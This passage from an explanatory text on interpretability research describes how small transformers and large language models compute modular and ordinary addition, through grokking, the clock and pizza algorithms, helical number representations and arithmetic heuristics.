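Nanda and colleagues then looked for the five frequencies in copies of the network saved earlier in training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. Over the next 8,000, its accuracy on new pairs barely changed, but removing the frequencies damaged its answers on the training pairs more and more. The network was gradually replacing memorized answers with the formula. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterward, as the weights that stored the memorized answers shrank away.

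The cause appears to be weight decay, a common training rule that pulls every weight towards zero. The formula needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favours it. The network never grokked when the researchers trained it without weight decay or a similar constraint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a later theory in which training favours the more efficient of the two solutions. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when further training uses too few examples.

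The frequencies seem to be accidental. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analysed a simplified version of the problem and found that a few components of a unit's random starting weights determine which frequency it learns. Another training run could therefore produce different frequencies but the same answers, much as in Breiman's Rashomon effect.

### The clock and the pizza

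Different settings can change the algorithm as well as the frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give every element the same weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and answered perfectly, but the researchers concluded that the networks used different algorithms.

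"The Clock and the Pizza" describes two methods that trained networks use to add numbers arranged on a circle. The clock method adds their angles, while the pizza method finds the point halfway between their positions. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies towards 2. The numbers 7 and 9 also give 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs that give 4 therefore have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, and each other answer has its own line. To get the answer, the network only has to find which slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

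The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. The network made up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With one circle it got 33 per cent of the answers right, and with three it got 91 per cent.

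This weakness helped Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. The pizza's score for each answer is the clock's score multiplied by

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|,

which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. In a pure clock, the score of the right answer doesn't depend on the difference between the inputs. In the network with fixed attention, it clearly did.

They also measured how the scores responded to a slight change in the representation of each input. Averaging treats both inputs alike, while the clock's multiplication generally doesn't. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two responses had a similarity of 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the other.

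For a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variation in the scores, while the pizza formula explained 99 per cent. A researcher who knew only the clock formula could easily have accepted 75 per cent as a decent fit. Before researchers can claim to have recovered an algorithm, they therefore have to think of serious alternatives and compare it with them.

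Most of the networks in the wider experiments used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. The researchers varied attention strength and network width, and only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work.

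### Whether they are really two algorithms

Two later papers from a McGill University group argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that first-layer units in both kinds of network receive nearly the same type of input, a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same form in a small model that combines modular addition with looking up the values of variables.

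McCracken and colleagues compare the method to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10, though neither remainder alone identifies it. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate group of candidates, and combining a few frequencies leaves one. The number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of p, as expected from the comparison.

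In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and found that the inputs to the units formed almost the same disc in both. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their appendix gives some reason for caution. The similarity measure Zhong and colleagues used still separated the two designs strongly on average, but some individual networks overlapped. A few units in the networks with ordinary attention also contained the kind of term that a clock would compute. Ordinary attention probably moves a network part of the way from the pizza towards the clock.

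This dispute is about how the network obtains the cosine of the sum, so it leaves the formula that Nanda and colleagues recovered mostly intact. They had described the units' outputs as containing products of waves, whereas the McGill group described the units' inputs as simple sums of waves. Each unit sets negative values to zero, and doing this to a sum of waves produces products, so both descriptions can be right.

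### Ordinary addition in language models

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that language models also use waves for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around as modular addition does (60 + 60 is 120, not 7 as it would be modulo 113). In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 per cent.

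They described each number inside the models with nine quantities. One grows steadily with the number, and the other eight give its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. With the steady quantity plotted as height, each circle becomes a spiral, so they call the arrangement a helix. For 37 + 45, the circle of period 10 can give the last digit, because 7 + 5 ends in 2. The circle of period 100 gives 82, and the steady quantity rules out 182. Unlike 14 or 35 in the small network, which arose by chance, these periods suit numbers written in base ten.

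To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum, such as 12 + 45, replaced its representation of 12 with a representation of 37, and measured how much the score for 82, the new correct answer, rose. At the most effective layer, using the model's own representation of the substituted number raised the new answer's score by 8.34 on average. The nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09.

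The helix was less successful on some other tasks. When GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, the statistical summary scored 6.65 and the helix 5.16, so the model's representation of numbers must contain more than the helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use a version of the clock algorithm to combine two helices into a third, for the answer. The models' activity just before they answer fits a helix for the sum. This is good evidence that the models represent the answer as a helix, but the argument over the clock and the pizza suggests it is weaker evidence that they computed the answer by adding angles.

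### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They searched for the units that most affected the answers to arithmetic problems. In the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 units per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to get the answers right.

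Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158, but also those of 157 and 159. Other units respond to other patterns, and 158 gets the highest score because it fits more of them. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they found neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table of answers.

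A program matched 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one type of pattern. It accepted a match when a unit's strongest responses overlapped with the pattern by more than 60 per cent, so the labels describe many units only roughly.

The two accounts partly describe the same units in different words. A unit that responds whenever the answer ends in 2 follows a heuristic, and its response is also a wave with a period of 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this reading. It found that only a few units in a Llama model matter for addition, and that they fall into groups by period. Changing the waves of period 2, 5 and 10 also changed the model's answers to questions about cycles, where counting restarts as it does after December. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit both accounts, since they show one path for the rough size of a sum and another for its last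 digit.

The accounts still differ on whether these parts form a general procedure. A working clock would add any two numbers below 100 correctly, but GPT-J gets almost one sum in five wrong. A set of heuristics that misses some cases would explain these errors more naturally. The replacement experiments can't settle the question, because both groups used only problems the model had answered correctly.

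*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. Its activations contained the last digit of each input, but almost no trace of the sum's last digit in the same form. Even when that representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than the model had seen in training. The paper notes that longer numbers also test whether a model can represent them at all, so the failure may not lie entirely in the addition.

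For now, these models seem to add with periodic parts but without a rule that works for numbers of any length. Other models may add differently, partly because of choices people make before training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that how numbers were split into tokens determined whether circles appeared. If an answer spans several three-digit tokens, the model has to add modulo 1,000 to produce each one, and it learns circles. If the whole answer is one token, several methods work, and which one the model learns depends on the training algorithm.

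### What it took to find the formula

Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. They had not known the algorithm beforehand, and the periodic patterns surprised them. But they knew exactly what function the network was supposed to compute, could run the network on every possible input, and had a standard mathematical tool for finding periodic patterns.

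Modular multiplication shows how much such knowledge can matter. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) uses discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so 4 × 3 is 2⁵, which leaves a remainder of 2. If the numbers are arranged by exponent, a network that multiplies can use the same kind of circle as one that adds. Someone who kept the numbers in their usual order could easily conclude that there was no formula.

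Even for modular addition, the explanation is incomplete. McCracken and colleagues found that a simple one-layer network used every possible frequency if it received the numbers as bare symbols, but only a handful if it could learn its own representation of them. They could not explain why, and they also don't know how many units each frequency needs.

The formula nonetheless accounts for the small network's answers almost completely. The test that removed everything outside the five frequencies comes close to ruling out hidden patterns like the asthma rule. But the network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could also have ruled out a harmful rule by checking every answer. A hospital can't check every answer the pneumonia network could give, and nobody has recovered a comparably complete formula from a network of that kind.
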